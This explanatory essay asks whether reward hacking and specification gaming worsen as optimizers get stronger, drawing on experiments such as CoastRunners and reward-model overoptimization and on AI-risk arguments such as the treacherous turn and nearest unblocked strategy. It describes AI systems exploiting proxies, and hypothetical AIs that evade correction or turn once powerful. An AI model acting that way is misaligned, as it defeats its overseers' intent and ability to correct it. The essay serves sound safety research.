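# Does proxy exploitation grow with optimizer strength? A test of one prediction of AI risk theory

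## What is proxy exploitation, and what would it mean for it to grow with optimizer strength?

In machine learning, proxy exploitation means raising a measured score by methods that do not serve the purpose behind the score. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming, or often just cheating when the measure is a test. It happens because developers can rarely measure what they want. For example, they train a chatbot on user ratings to make its conversation helpful, and they check that code works by running unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program's parts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives both examples in a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risk from AI.

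A boat race in a video game shows how proxy exploitation arises. In 2016 OpenAI was training agents on games, including CoastRunners, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the training algorithm makes those that earn a high numerical reward more likely. Most people who play CoastRunners understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if they can. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the team had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and so had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

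The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon instead of racing. It turned there in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players.

The game score was the proxy, the measure that OpenAI's training optimized the agent for. Finishing the race was the true objective, which the team meant the score to track. Circling the lagoon was the exploitation, since it raised the score without helping the agent finish the race. The training algorithm itself worked properly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such cases in general to how people specified the task. They also describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue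 one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it.

With suitable scores one can put a number on the mismatch. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, where x is the prompt or situation and y the system's output, and takes the difference between them. Written so that a bigger number is worse, the proxy-true gap is

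$$\text{gap}(x,y) = \tilde{r}(x,y) - r^{*}(x,y).$$

Subtracting one score from the other is meaningful only if both use the same scale. Points and finished races are on different scales, so nobody can say how large the boat's gap was.

### The existence claim and the comparative claim

The boat example supports the existence claim that optimized systems will sometimes exploit their proxies. Some writers on AI risk also made the comparative claim that stronger optimizers will exploit proxies in more extreme and less foreseeable ways, and do more harm to the true objective. The boat alone cannot test this second claim, because a test needs at least two optimizers of different strengths pursuing the same flawed score. Krakovna and colleagues reason that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm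 cannot find it and so stays closer to what the designer had in mind.

The comparative claim has three parts (a wider gap, more extreme exploits, and exploits that designers could not foresee), and one can hold without the others. If the race lasted twice as long, the agent would circle the lagoon for longer and score roughly double, still without finishing the course. The gap would widen, but the exploit would be the same loop, and anyone who had watched the shorter run would expect it. If a stronger agent instead found a bug that let it write any number into the score counter, its exploit would be more extreme, because it would no longer need to play the game. But if it wrote a number equal to the looping boat's total, the gap would not widen.

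So "more extreme" needs a meaning separate from the size of the gap. A workable one is how far the method is from anything the designer would recognise as an attempt at the task. That distance can increase abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies (the models being optimized, which choose the actions) to control a car joining a simulated highway, with average traffic speed as the proxy for short journeys. Small policies let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other traffic fast and left the passenger stuck.

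Foreseeability is the hardest part to define because it depends on people's expectations as much as on the machine's behavior. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. They also warn about hindsight bias, which is overestimating how predictable an event was once it has happened. The lagoon exploit, for example, looks obvious now. An unforeseen solution can also be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues cite Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts, and they concede that there is no objective way to separate desirable surprises from undesirable ones. To count toward the comparative claim, an exploit therefore has to be both unforeseen and harmful to the true objective.

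A fourth question is whether stronger systems exploit proxies *more often*. It is the easiest to answer by counting, because it requires only the exploit rate, the share of attempts in which a model tries to exploit the proxy. But the exploit rate can fall while the total loss rises. If a weak agent exploits its proxy in 10 runs out of 100, with a loss of 1 unit each time, and a strong agent does so in 2 runs out of 100, with a loss of 20 units each time, the exploit rate falls to a fifth while the total loss rises from 10 to 40. These numbers are invented, but the evidence does seem to differ between the two questions. Rogero finds that more capable models exploit proxies in more sophisticated ways, and that results are mixed on whether they do it more often. The second finding deserves some trust because Rogero's institute has a settled view of the danger, and mixed results do little to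 support that view.

### Four meanings of "stronger"

One sense of optimizer strength is the amount of optimization applied. A shop that tries three headlines on its website and keeps the one with the most clicks is optimizing a little. If it tries three thousand and applies the same rule, it is optimizing a lot, even though its writers are no more skilled. Best-of-n sampling works in almost the same way for language models. Researchers draw n outputs from a model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Running more steps of reinforcement learning is another way to apply more optimization.

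Strength can also mean the size of the policy, which researchers count in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A chatbot that runs on a phone is smaller than a version of it that needs a data centre. Strength can also mean the range of actions open to the system. A coding agent that can edit the tests as well as the program has more ways to make the tests pass than one that can edit only the program, however capable either one is. Finally, strength can mean general capability, or how well a system does across many kinds of task. People usually mean this when they call a newly released model stronger than the last.

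Papers do not always keep these apart. Pan and colleagues define "optimization power" as the effective search space of policies that an agent has access to. That space depends on model size, training steps, the available actions and the quality of the agent's observations. Changing the quality of the observations alters what the system can perceive but not its size or training. The definition is sensible, but the quantity can't be measured directly, so they varied one component at a time. They add that larger models do not always make more capable agents.

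An experiment by OpenAI researchers shows that an optimizer can be stronger in one sense and weaker in another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy, a reward model that learns to imitate preferences and whose score then serves as the training signal. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for the true objective. The 6-billion model was stronger in both size and capability, since it gave better answers from the start. But after the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, it had moved less far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between an optimized policy and the original. By amount of optimization it was, if anything, the weaker one. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the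 same for both models, contrary to the researchers' intuition that a larger policy would overoptimize substantially faster, meaning that its score on the true objective would start to fall sooner. Two sizes are thin evidence about policy size in general, but the experiment does show that we can't say whether the stronger optimizer exploited the proxy more without specifying which kind of strength we mean.

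Even the amount of optimization has no common unit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to optimize past its peak, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

### Prediction and accommodation

Whether this evidence supports the theories behind the comparative claim depends partly on what the theorists knew when they made the claim. A novel prediction is a consequence of a theory that the theorist did not use to build the theory and stated before anyone had the evidence. In accommodation, the theorist fits the theory to facts already known.

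The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains why the difference might matter with a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches a coin land 99 times, recites the sequence, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the results of all 100 tosses before the first one, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both give the same 100 results, and the same 99 tosses support them, yet most of us would trust the second person far more about the last toss. The first person needed only memory to recite the 99 results, but someone guessing them in advance would succeed about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person much more likely has some method that works.

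AI risk theory's claim that proxy exploitation exists is close to a report of what people had already seen. In 1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) already referred to "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and misspecified goals made up one of the four categories. Most such stories had previously spread only by word of mouth. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. People with no theory of AI also know examples of proxy exploitation, such as King Midas or pupils who copy their homework.

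There is also a mathematical reason to expect such cases. Call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (every way of choosing actions with some probability), a proxy that doesn't rank policies exactly as the true objective does can be unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A constant reward is useless for training, so any useful but imperfect proxy leaves room for exploitation somewhere in that set. This result doesn't depend on the optimizer's strength. It also doesn't establish that a given system will find a policy that exploits the proxy, and for finite sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist.

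The known cases of proxy exploitation can provide only weak evidence for AI risk theory over scepticism about it. Evidence favours one theory over another by the ratio of its probabilities under the two theories. If a believer in AI risk theory had given a 99 percent chance that some cases would turn up, and a sceptic 95 percent, finding them favours the believer by a factor of only 1.04.

Some philosophers deny that timing matters in itself. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes held that a hypothesis put forward in advance looks better only because its author usually has independent grounds for it. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a fact novel. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, lists three accounts, on which a fact is novel if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory, if the theorist did not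 build the theory to fit it, or if no rival theory explains it. The odd orbit of Mercury fails on the first account because astronomers knew about it before Einstein explained it, but it passes on the other two, at least if he did not rely on it in constructing general relativity. Proxy exploitation as a general phenomenon does badly on all three, because practitioners already knew of it, anyone constructing a theory of AI risk could draw on it, and people who rejected the theory expected it as well. The examples can still count in the theory's favor, since according to *State of the field*, a review of the debate, even those who prize prediction largely agree that accommodated evidence gives some support.

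The comparative claim is better suited to a test, because anecdotes about single systems don't establish a trend, and someone who predicted in advance that the gap would widen with strength could have turned out wrong. Gao and colleagues followed the right procedure on a small scale. They chose a formula for the gold score under best-of-n after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, which they rightly call a true advance prediction. But they predicted the shape of a curve, and we can't tell from a curve of scores whether the exploits behind it were strange or foreseeable.

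### Which evidence bears on which part

The available studies vary different kinds of strength and record different things, so each can speak to only some of the claim.

| Evidence | Strength that varies | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model overoptimization experiments | Mainly the amount of optimization | The proxy-true gap, because a separate score stands in for the true objective | Whether exploits change in kind |
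| Controlled studies of larger policies | Policy size, and in some studies training steps or range of actions | The gap, and changes in behaviour where researchers inspect it | Whether results from small simulated worlds carry over to language models |
| Records of cheating by released language models | General capability, with size, training and tools often changing too | The exploit rate, and in single cases how extreme an exploit was | Which change made the difference, and usually the size of the gap |

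None of these kinds of evidence settles by itself whether an exploit was foreseeable. For that, one would want to compare what the system did with expectations the designers wrote down before the run, such as a dated list of exploits they had thought of and tried to block. Without such a list, the next best evidence is a designer's report of having been surprised. Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are generally in a good position to give such a report, but it is still one person's account after the fact, and a designer who had thought harder might have foreseen the exploit.

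## Did AI risk writers state the comparative claim before it was tested?

Several AI risk writers published versions of the claim between 2014 and 2020. The first studies designed to vary optimizer strength, by Pan and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, came out in 2022. But the early writers did not agree on what makes an optimizer stronger, and some stated the claim so loosely that many different results would have fitted it. How much credit each writer deserves for predicting the 2022 results therefore depends on how they worded the claim.

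### Bostrom and Russell in 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* paraphrases the term as an AI reaching its final goal in a way that goes against what the programmers intended when they set it. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making people smile. Most of us would expect it to tell jokes, but it could also paralyse people's facial muscles into a permanent smile. If the programmers changed the goal to making people happy, the AI could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. People interpret requests through biases and filters that a superintelligent machine may lack, according to a summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

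The optimizer in these examples is very strong. Bostrom assumes a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody can stop it. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for a reading group that worked through the book in late 2014, explains that developers can fail in this way only after they have succeeded in building an unprecedentedly competent agent. Many other failures produce an AI that doesn't do much.

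Bostrom thought that among weak systems the smarter ones would be safer, but that beyond some pivot point the smarter ones would be more dangerous. His main reason was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. So he would have expected the more capable of two weak systems to exploit its proxy less.

Bostrom agrees that a very intelligent machine would understand what its programmers had meant, but argues that its goal would still be to produce smiles. The comparative claim depends on this argument, because if understanding people's intentions led a system to act on them, stronger systems might well exploit their proxies less.

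In November 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a more mathematical version in an online debate, in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). He considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a program divides a city's fixed budget among twenty services, and its only objective is to shorten commutes. Here n is 20, and k might be 2, for roads and buses. Every pound spent on parks or libraries is a pound less for transport, so the budget that shortens commutes most gives parks and libraries nothing.

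Russell did not mention optimizer strength in this sentence. He described where the optimum lies, and the reader has to supply the assumption that a stronger optimizer gets closer to it, so that a weak program would trim the parks budget while a strong one would abolish it. He discussed capability separately, as a reason to worry about the size of the harm. He warned that a highly capable decision maker could affect humanity irreversibly, especially if the internet connected it to the world's screens and infrastructure.

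*Of myths and moonshine* gave no examples. Someone in the reading group quoted the sentence and asked whether there was more information about this happening in practice. A later post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, questions whether the sentence is obviously true. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says it probably holds if the system pushes some of the k variables to values that would not occur naturally, but things might be different if those variables need only reach plausible values. For example, a program that only had to bring the average commute under forty minutes might do so without affecting the parks.

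### Yudkowsky's Arbital articles, 2015 and 2016

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the idea in the most detail, in articles for Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. The earliest with a firm date, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), is from July 2015 and concerns foreseeability. It calls an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, though he knows it won't knock the board over. A stronger form of uncontainability applies to agents that know facts we don't. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand running river water over its surfaces, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

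Yudkowsky was writing there about all strategies, both good and bad, and he added two qualifications. A perfect player can't surprise people in a game as small as tic-tac-toe, because people can search the whole game too. A program less competent than a person can still be unpredictable if it searches where people find it hard to follow. He thought that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things could be read this way. If he was right, Lehman and colleagues' collection provides little evidence about whether surprises increase with optimizer strength.

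In Yudkowsky's argument, surprising strategies become harmful when the goal is also flawed, a combination he called an unforeseen maximum. The programmers choose a goal because the best way they can think of to achieve it is good, but the AI finds a way that scores higher and is not good. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing the data from its senses, which he expected to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky objected in the question session that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts a long, regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing, and the AI could repeat this forever.

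In *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited on 12 March 2016, Yudkowsky went further and hypothesised that the maximum of most goals we could write down would look to us like a "weird extreme". His example was again smiles. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. This outcome depends on maximisation as well as on ambiguity in the word "smile". An AI that picked at random among the things that count as smiles might well pick an odd one, but an AI that wants as many as possible is pushed systematically towards the smallest ones, because it can make more of them.

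Edge instantiation also includes a story based on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. You ask an agent to fill a cauldron, thinking of about four buckets. If the goal is scored by the amount of water, 4,000 buckets are better than 4, and the agent floods the building. You forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, and it builds other agents to carry the water. You then rewrite the goal so that it is worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. Extra water no longer adds to the score, but the agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron.

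This last step is relevant to the doubt about Russell's sentence. A goal with a ceiling can still drive an agent to extremes if the agent maximizes the chance of reaching the ceiling. For example, a program that had to get commutes under forty minutes might strip the parks budget to be more certain of succeeding. How far this applies to real systems depends on whether they try to gain the last fraction of a percent in the probability of success.

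Near the end of the article, Yudkowsky states the comparative claim explicitly, calling the problem "much less severe for nonadvanced agents". He gives two reasons. Advanced agents search more possible solutions than people do, so nobody should trust an attempt to picture them all and check that the best one is safe. And an agent that gains new options may switch from solutions that look normal to ones that look extreme.

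Arbital's *Context disaster* is about that second change, which Yudkowsky also called a context change. A young AI trained to produce smiles can get them only by doing its work well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers tickling, which the programmers correct. Later still it understands people better and considers giving them heroin. The goal stays broadly the same throughout, but the AI's options for pursuing it change.

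The article puts this into symbols. Let Π₁ be the plans that the AI can invent and carry out early on, and Π₂ the wider set available later. U is the goal it pursues and V is what people really value, on a scale where 0 means never having run the AI at all. Slightly simplified, a context change occurs when

$$\pi_i=\underset{\pi\in\Pi_i}{\operatorname{optimum}}\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi],\qquad \mathbb{E}[V\mid\pi_1]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[V\mid\pi_2]<0.$$

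The best plan for U among the early options (π₁) helps people, but the best plan for U among the later options (π₂) harms them. In the full version, the AI also expects its early plan to turn out well by our standards. In a treacherous turn, the AI already expects a bad outcome and the programmers don't.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI that programmers keep correcting as it grows more capable. Its goal is human happiness, and it begins by organising files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It gets slightly smarter and turns to cocaine. When they penalise every scheduled drug, it thinks about inventing a new one. As they add more penalties, it considers building a separate machine to hand out the heroin, then paying people to do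 it, then advertising to persuade people to take it voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to the garbage and all seems well, until it is too capable for anyone to correct and notices that it could alter human brains to make their own opiates.

The AI in this story gets stronger in small steps, and only the last step requires a superintelligence, so the story is closer to an experiment than anything in Bostrom's account. But it fits poorly with the idea that strong agents are hard to predict. The AI makes the smallest change that avoids the latest penalty, so anyone who had seen the heroin plan could have guessed at cocaine. Yudkowsky may think we can predict that there will be another exploit but not which one, at least once the agent is smarter than we are.

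The article also states that the problem arises only when the system is searching for whatever satisfies its goal, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar strategies, and nobody has defined exactly what is valuable in it. A chess program avoids the problem because its designers can define a win precisely.

One commenter agreed with most of this but doubted that it described anything people would build. It seemed to him that maximizing something while ruling out bad solutions with makeshift penalties was so obviously doomed that reasonable researchers would do something else. The author suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". The author expected that they would, and thought the commenter did not. This is a serious limit on the claim, because the reasoning could be sound and still apply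 to no actual system. Training against a reward model does push towards the maximum of a score, though only for as many steps as the developers choose.

The archived copies of the articles on context change and nearest unblocked strategies are undated, but Yudkowsky referred to both problems by name in *Edge instantiation*, so the ideas go back at least to March 2016.

### Ordinary machine learning, 2016 to 2020

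In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with the kinds of systems that machine learning researchers were then building. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments became more complex. This was a prediction about the exploit rate, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not addressed. The paper's argument was an analogy with software: just as bigger programs have more bugs, an agent with more available strategies is more likely to have one that hacks the reward. The paper also described how a proxy that correlates well with the task can stop doing so under strong optimization.

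Two of the co-authors later co-wrote the 2022 studies, Jacob Steinhardt with Pan and John Schulman with Gao. That makes it hard to argue that somebody fitted the prediction to the results afterwards. It also means that people who expected an effect designed the experiments to test for it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, came closest to naming a quantity that an experimenter could vary. In their usage, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They held that the importance of these effects depends on "the amount of power directed towards optimizing the proxy", and that AI makes the issue especially critical because it offers more such power. They open by describing what happens when people use a metric so heavily that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". This is a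 fair description of overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues measured four years later.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and for one of them they say outright that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The first few go up in windy places and work well. If the planner builds a great many, the windmills slow the wind and the model is no longer accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant say that more optimization can do harm in such cases, but not that it must, or how much optimization it would take.

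Krakovna and colleagues stated the claim most clearly in 2020, when they compared a very good algorithm with a poorer one on the same flawed specification. Pan and colleagues used much the same design two years later.

### How precise were these statements?

The writers meant different things by "stronger", and their statements cover different parts of the comparative claim.

| Date | Idea | What "stronger" means | Part of the claim |
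|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Perverse instantiation | General capability, at the level of superintelligence | More extreme and unforeseen methods, with catastrophic harm |
| November 2014 | Unconstrained variables | Left open; capability affects only the size of the harm | Extreme outcomes |
| July 2015 | Cognitive uncontainability | General capability compared with ours | Less foreseeable strategies, whether harmful or not |
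| By March 2016 | Edge instantiation | General capability, "advanced" against "nonadvanced" | More extreme methods |
| By March 2016 | Context change | A wider range of options, from greater capability or from release into the world | Harm that appears only later |
| By March 2016 | Nearest unblocked strategy | Small increases in capability | A new exploit after each correction |
| June 2016 | Reward hacking in *Concrete Problems* | Complexity of the agent and its environment | A higher exploit rate |
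| 2018 | Goodhart effects | Amount of optimization | A proxy that comes apart from the goal, with possible harm |
| 2020 | Specification gaming | Quality of the learning algorithm | More extreme methods |

Nobody on this list drew a curve relating optimizer strength to harm. The inequalities for a context change come closest, but they require only a positive value early and a negative value late. Both a steady decline and years of improvement followed by a collapse would satisfy them.

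Numerical estimates are almost as scarce. The article on context change has a scale from 1 to 10 for how shocked we should be if an AI's good behavior during development didn't carry over, on which people who think alignment is difficult would choose about 1. But that scale rates how likely some failure is, not how large it would be. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky left a note to insert a probability bar under three of his main conclusions but gave no figure for any of them.

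Bostrom does not say where his pivot point lies, and Yudkowsky's threshold depends on the word "advanced". Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says the word has no neat definition and lists properties that might qualify an agent, such as learning new domains, understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and devising real-world strategies that we did not foresee. Including that last property makes the claim about foreseeability harder to test, because advanced agents will then be hard to foresee partly by definition.

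A commenter on that article complained that the author seemed to switch between discussing extremely powerful agents and agents of intermediate power, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The distinction matters for dating the prediction. Every system in the 2022 studies was intermediate at best, so those studies test the claim if it covers intermediate agents but hardly test it if it concerns only extremely powerful ones. None of the writers gave a date for the claim that would settle which kind of agent they meant.

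Bostrom and Yudkowsky also both allowed for a quiet early period. Yudkowsky wrote that mistakes of this kind might not show up in a young AI, or might show up mildly and seem easy to fix, so that people who trusted experiments would wrongly believe they had dealt with them. He had a reason to say this, because the intended behavior may really be the best option for an agent with few options. Still, the allowance makes the claim very hard to refute with weak systems, since it fits both good behavior and mild misbehavior. Neither result can support the claim much, so experiments on small models support Yudkowsky's version less than its date would suggest.

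Amodei, Krakovna and their colleagues made no such allowance in their main statements. They were writing about ordinary learning algorithms, and if a run of experiments had shown that better algorithms exploited a fixed flawed reward no more than worse ones did, that would have counted against those statements.

### What the 2022 studies could confirm

The idea that exploits become more extreme is the strongest candidate for an advance prediction. Yudkowsky had published it, with a reason, by March 2016. Six years later, in Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, larger policies switched to blocking the ramp. That switch loosely resembles a context change, but Yudkowsky was writing about agents that become more intelligent and gain new options, while this experiment made the policy larger and kept its options the same.

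The writers were vaguer about the widening gap between the proxy and the true objective. Manheim and Garrabrant tied the problem to the amount of optimization, which Gao and colleagues varied, but did not say how fast the gap would grow or at what point the true objective would start to fall. The formula that Gao and colleagues tested did not come from such general warnings.

Yudkowsky stated the claim about foreseeability in 2015 but gave no method for deciding how unforeseeable an exploit was, and the 2022 studies did not provide one either.

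No one in this group made a prediction about policy size alone. *Concrete Problems* comes closest with its remark about complex agents, but an agent can be complex because of its tools or surroundings as well as its parameters. Gao and colleagues stated a definite expectation about size, but their results did not support it.

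## Why should a stronger optimizer widen the gap between proxy and goal?

An auction shows the basic mechanism. Suppose an item is worth exactly $10 to every bidder, but each bidder estimates its value with some random error. The estimates are right on average, but the highest bid probably comes from someone who guessed too high, so winners tend to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* starts from this example and argues that a more powerful AI will find larger errors in whatever measure people give it.

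### The optimizer's curse

A person choosing among several options has the same trouble. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the person's estimates of their value are typically off by about $2. Five others would each lose $20, and those estimates are typically off by $100. The errors average out to zero, but the person will still choose a losing action about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate among the losing actions is usually well above the highest among the good ones, which is about $12.

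The general result is short. Let V_j be the true value of option j, U_j an estimate of it that is right on average, and i* the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{i^*}]\;\ge\;\max_j V_j\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}].$$

The left inequality holds because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of every other option, including the best one. The right inequality holds because no option is better than the best one. So, on average, the estimate of the chosen option is either too high or correct.

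This shows that a gap exists, but not that it grows. It usually grows when we compare more options of the same kind, since the largest of a thousand errors tends to exceed the largest of ten. But if one of the added options is so much better than the rest that no estimation error could hide it, we will choose it, and the gap shrinks to almost nothing. Arbital lists this among the conditions that make a wide search safe, along with very precise estimates. Another is that errors mostly affect all options alike, since overstating every value by $5, for example, doesn't change the ranking.

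A Bayesian remedy is to start from a belief about how good such options usually are and distrust estimates far above it. According to Arbital, this assumes the starting belief is right, and a wide enough search will find the places where it is wrong.

### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write long programs. Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this law with the optimizer's curse. If developers give an AI a goal U that they hope matches their values V, a search for high U will also tend to find outcomes where U is higher than V, even if the AI has no ill will.

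Yudkowsky expected the problem to worsen as the AI became more powerful, because it would search a larger space and find smaller loopholes. He also described how greater knowledge could make it worse. Developers might try to stay safe by making the AI cautious wherever it is unsure what they value. Suppose they define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shouted warning as useful information about those values. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain that giving people heroin satisfies the definition as written. After that, it learns nothing new from hearing "stop!" The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's ignorance had kept it from acting on the harmful part.

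Arbital concedes that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this argument holds, and gives a counterexample from Garrabrant. If the goal and the proxy are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the outcome with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, and will probably be very good.

### A noisy proxy and a flawed one

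Two small calculations show how much the kind of error matters. Both use best-of-n on a model whose output quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

With the noisy proxy, the score is the true quality plus an independent error that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so on average half of any high score is error.

The flawed proxy measures quality perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 contains a flaw that gives it a score of 10 when its true value is −5. No ordinary output scores near 10, so best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever the n draws include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1 percent for 10 draws and 63 percent for 1,000.

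| Proxy | Draws | Proxy score | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Noisy | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Noisy | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Flawed | 10 | 1.62 | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| Flawed | 100 | 3.22 | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Flawed | 1,000 | 7.51 | −1.97 | 9.48 |

The gap widens in both cases. With the noisy proxy, the gap roughly doubles between 10 and 1,000 draws, but so does the true value, so a user would be right to keep drawing. With the flawed proxy, the true value peaks at about 1.9 near 50 draws, then falls to almost exactly −5 at 10,000 draws.

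At 100 draws the two proxies produce nearly the same true value, so a test at that level would not show which one is dangerous. Comparing how well each score correlates with quality across ordinary outputs would favor the flawed proxy, which has the higher correlation (0.89 against 0.71). Making the flaw rarer only means that it takes more draws to cause a failure. If one output in a million had the flaw, best-of-1,000 would do very well, but best-of-10-million would almost always return a flawed output.

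### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant would classify these two proxies differently. The noisy one shows the regressional effect, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. They consider this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the top scorers.

The flawed proxy is closer to the extremal effect, in which the proxy and the goal are related differently in extreme conditions than in ordinary ones. This can happen because the designers' model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the conditions themselves change. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so its readings no longer match the damage the wind does.

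A causal effect happens when someone changes the measure directly, breaking its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without teaching anybody. Drawing more outputs from a chatbot can't do this, because it doesn't give the optimizer a way to change the measure. The kind of strength that matters for this effect is therefore the range of actions the optimizer can take.

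Adversarial effects come from other agents with goals of their own. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. How bad this gets depends more on the breeders' ingenuity than on the effort the officials put into the scheme.

### How often large errors occur

The noisy proxy was harmless because very large errors were very rare. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. Human height has a light tail, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if they have a combined fortune of $10 billion, probably only one of them is a billionaire.

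The same reasoning applies to a proxy score that is the sum of quality and error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes what happens as the top share of candidates selected shrinks, when the error is independent of the goal.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then stays level |
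| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though the proxy slowly becomes less informative among the top candidates |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | The goal rises, falls sharply, and returns to its average without any selection |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among the very top candidates, a higher proxy score goes with a lower goal |

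Even in the third row, strict selection does no worse than picking at random. Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that a proxy with a 0.9 correlation to the goal is safe only for selecting roughly the top half, and that safely selecting the top 1 percent takes a correlation of 0.99995. Their calculations for log-normal errors suggest that the goal can rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, though they question how reliable those numbers are.

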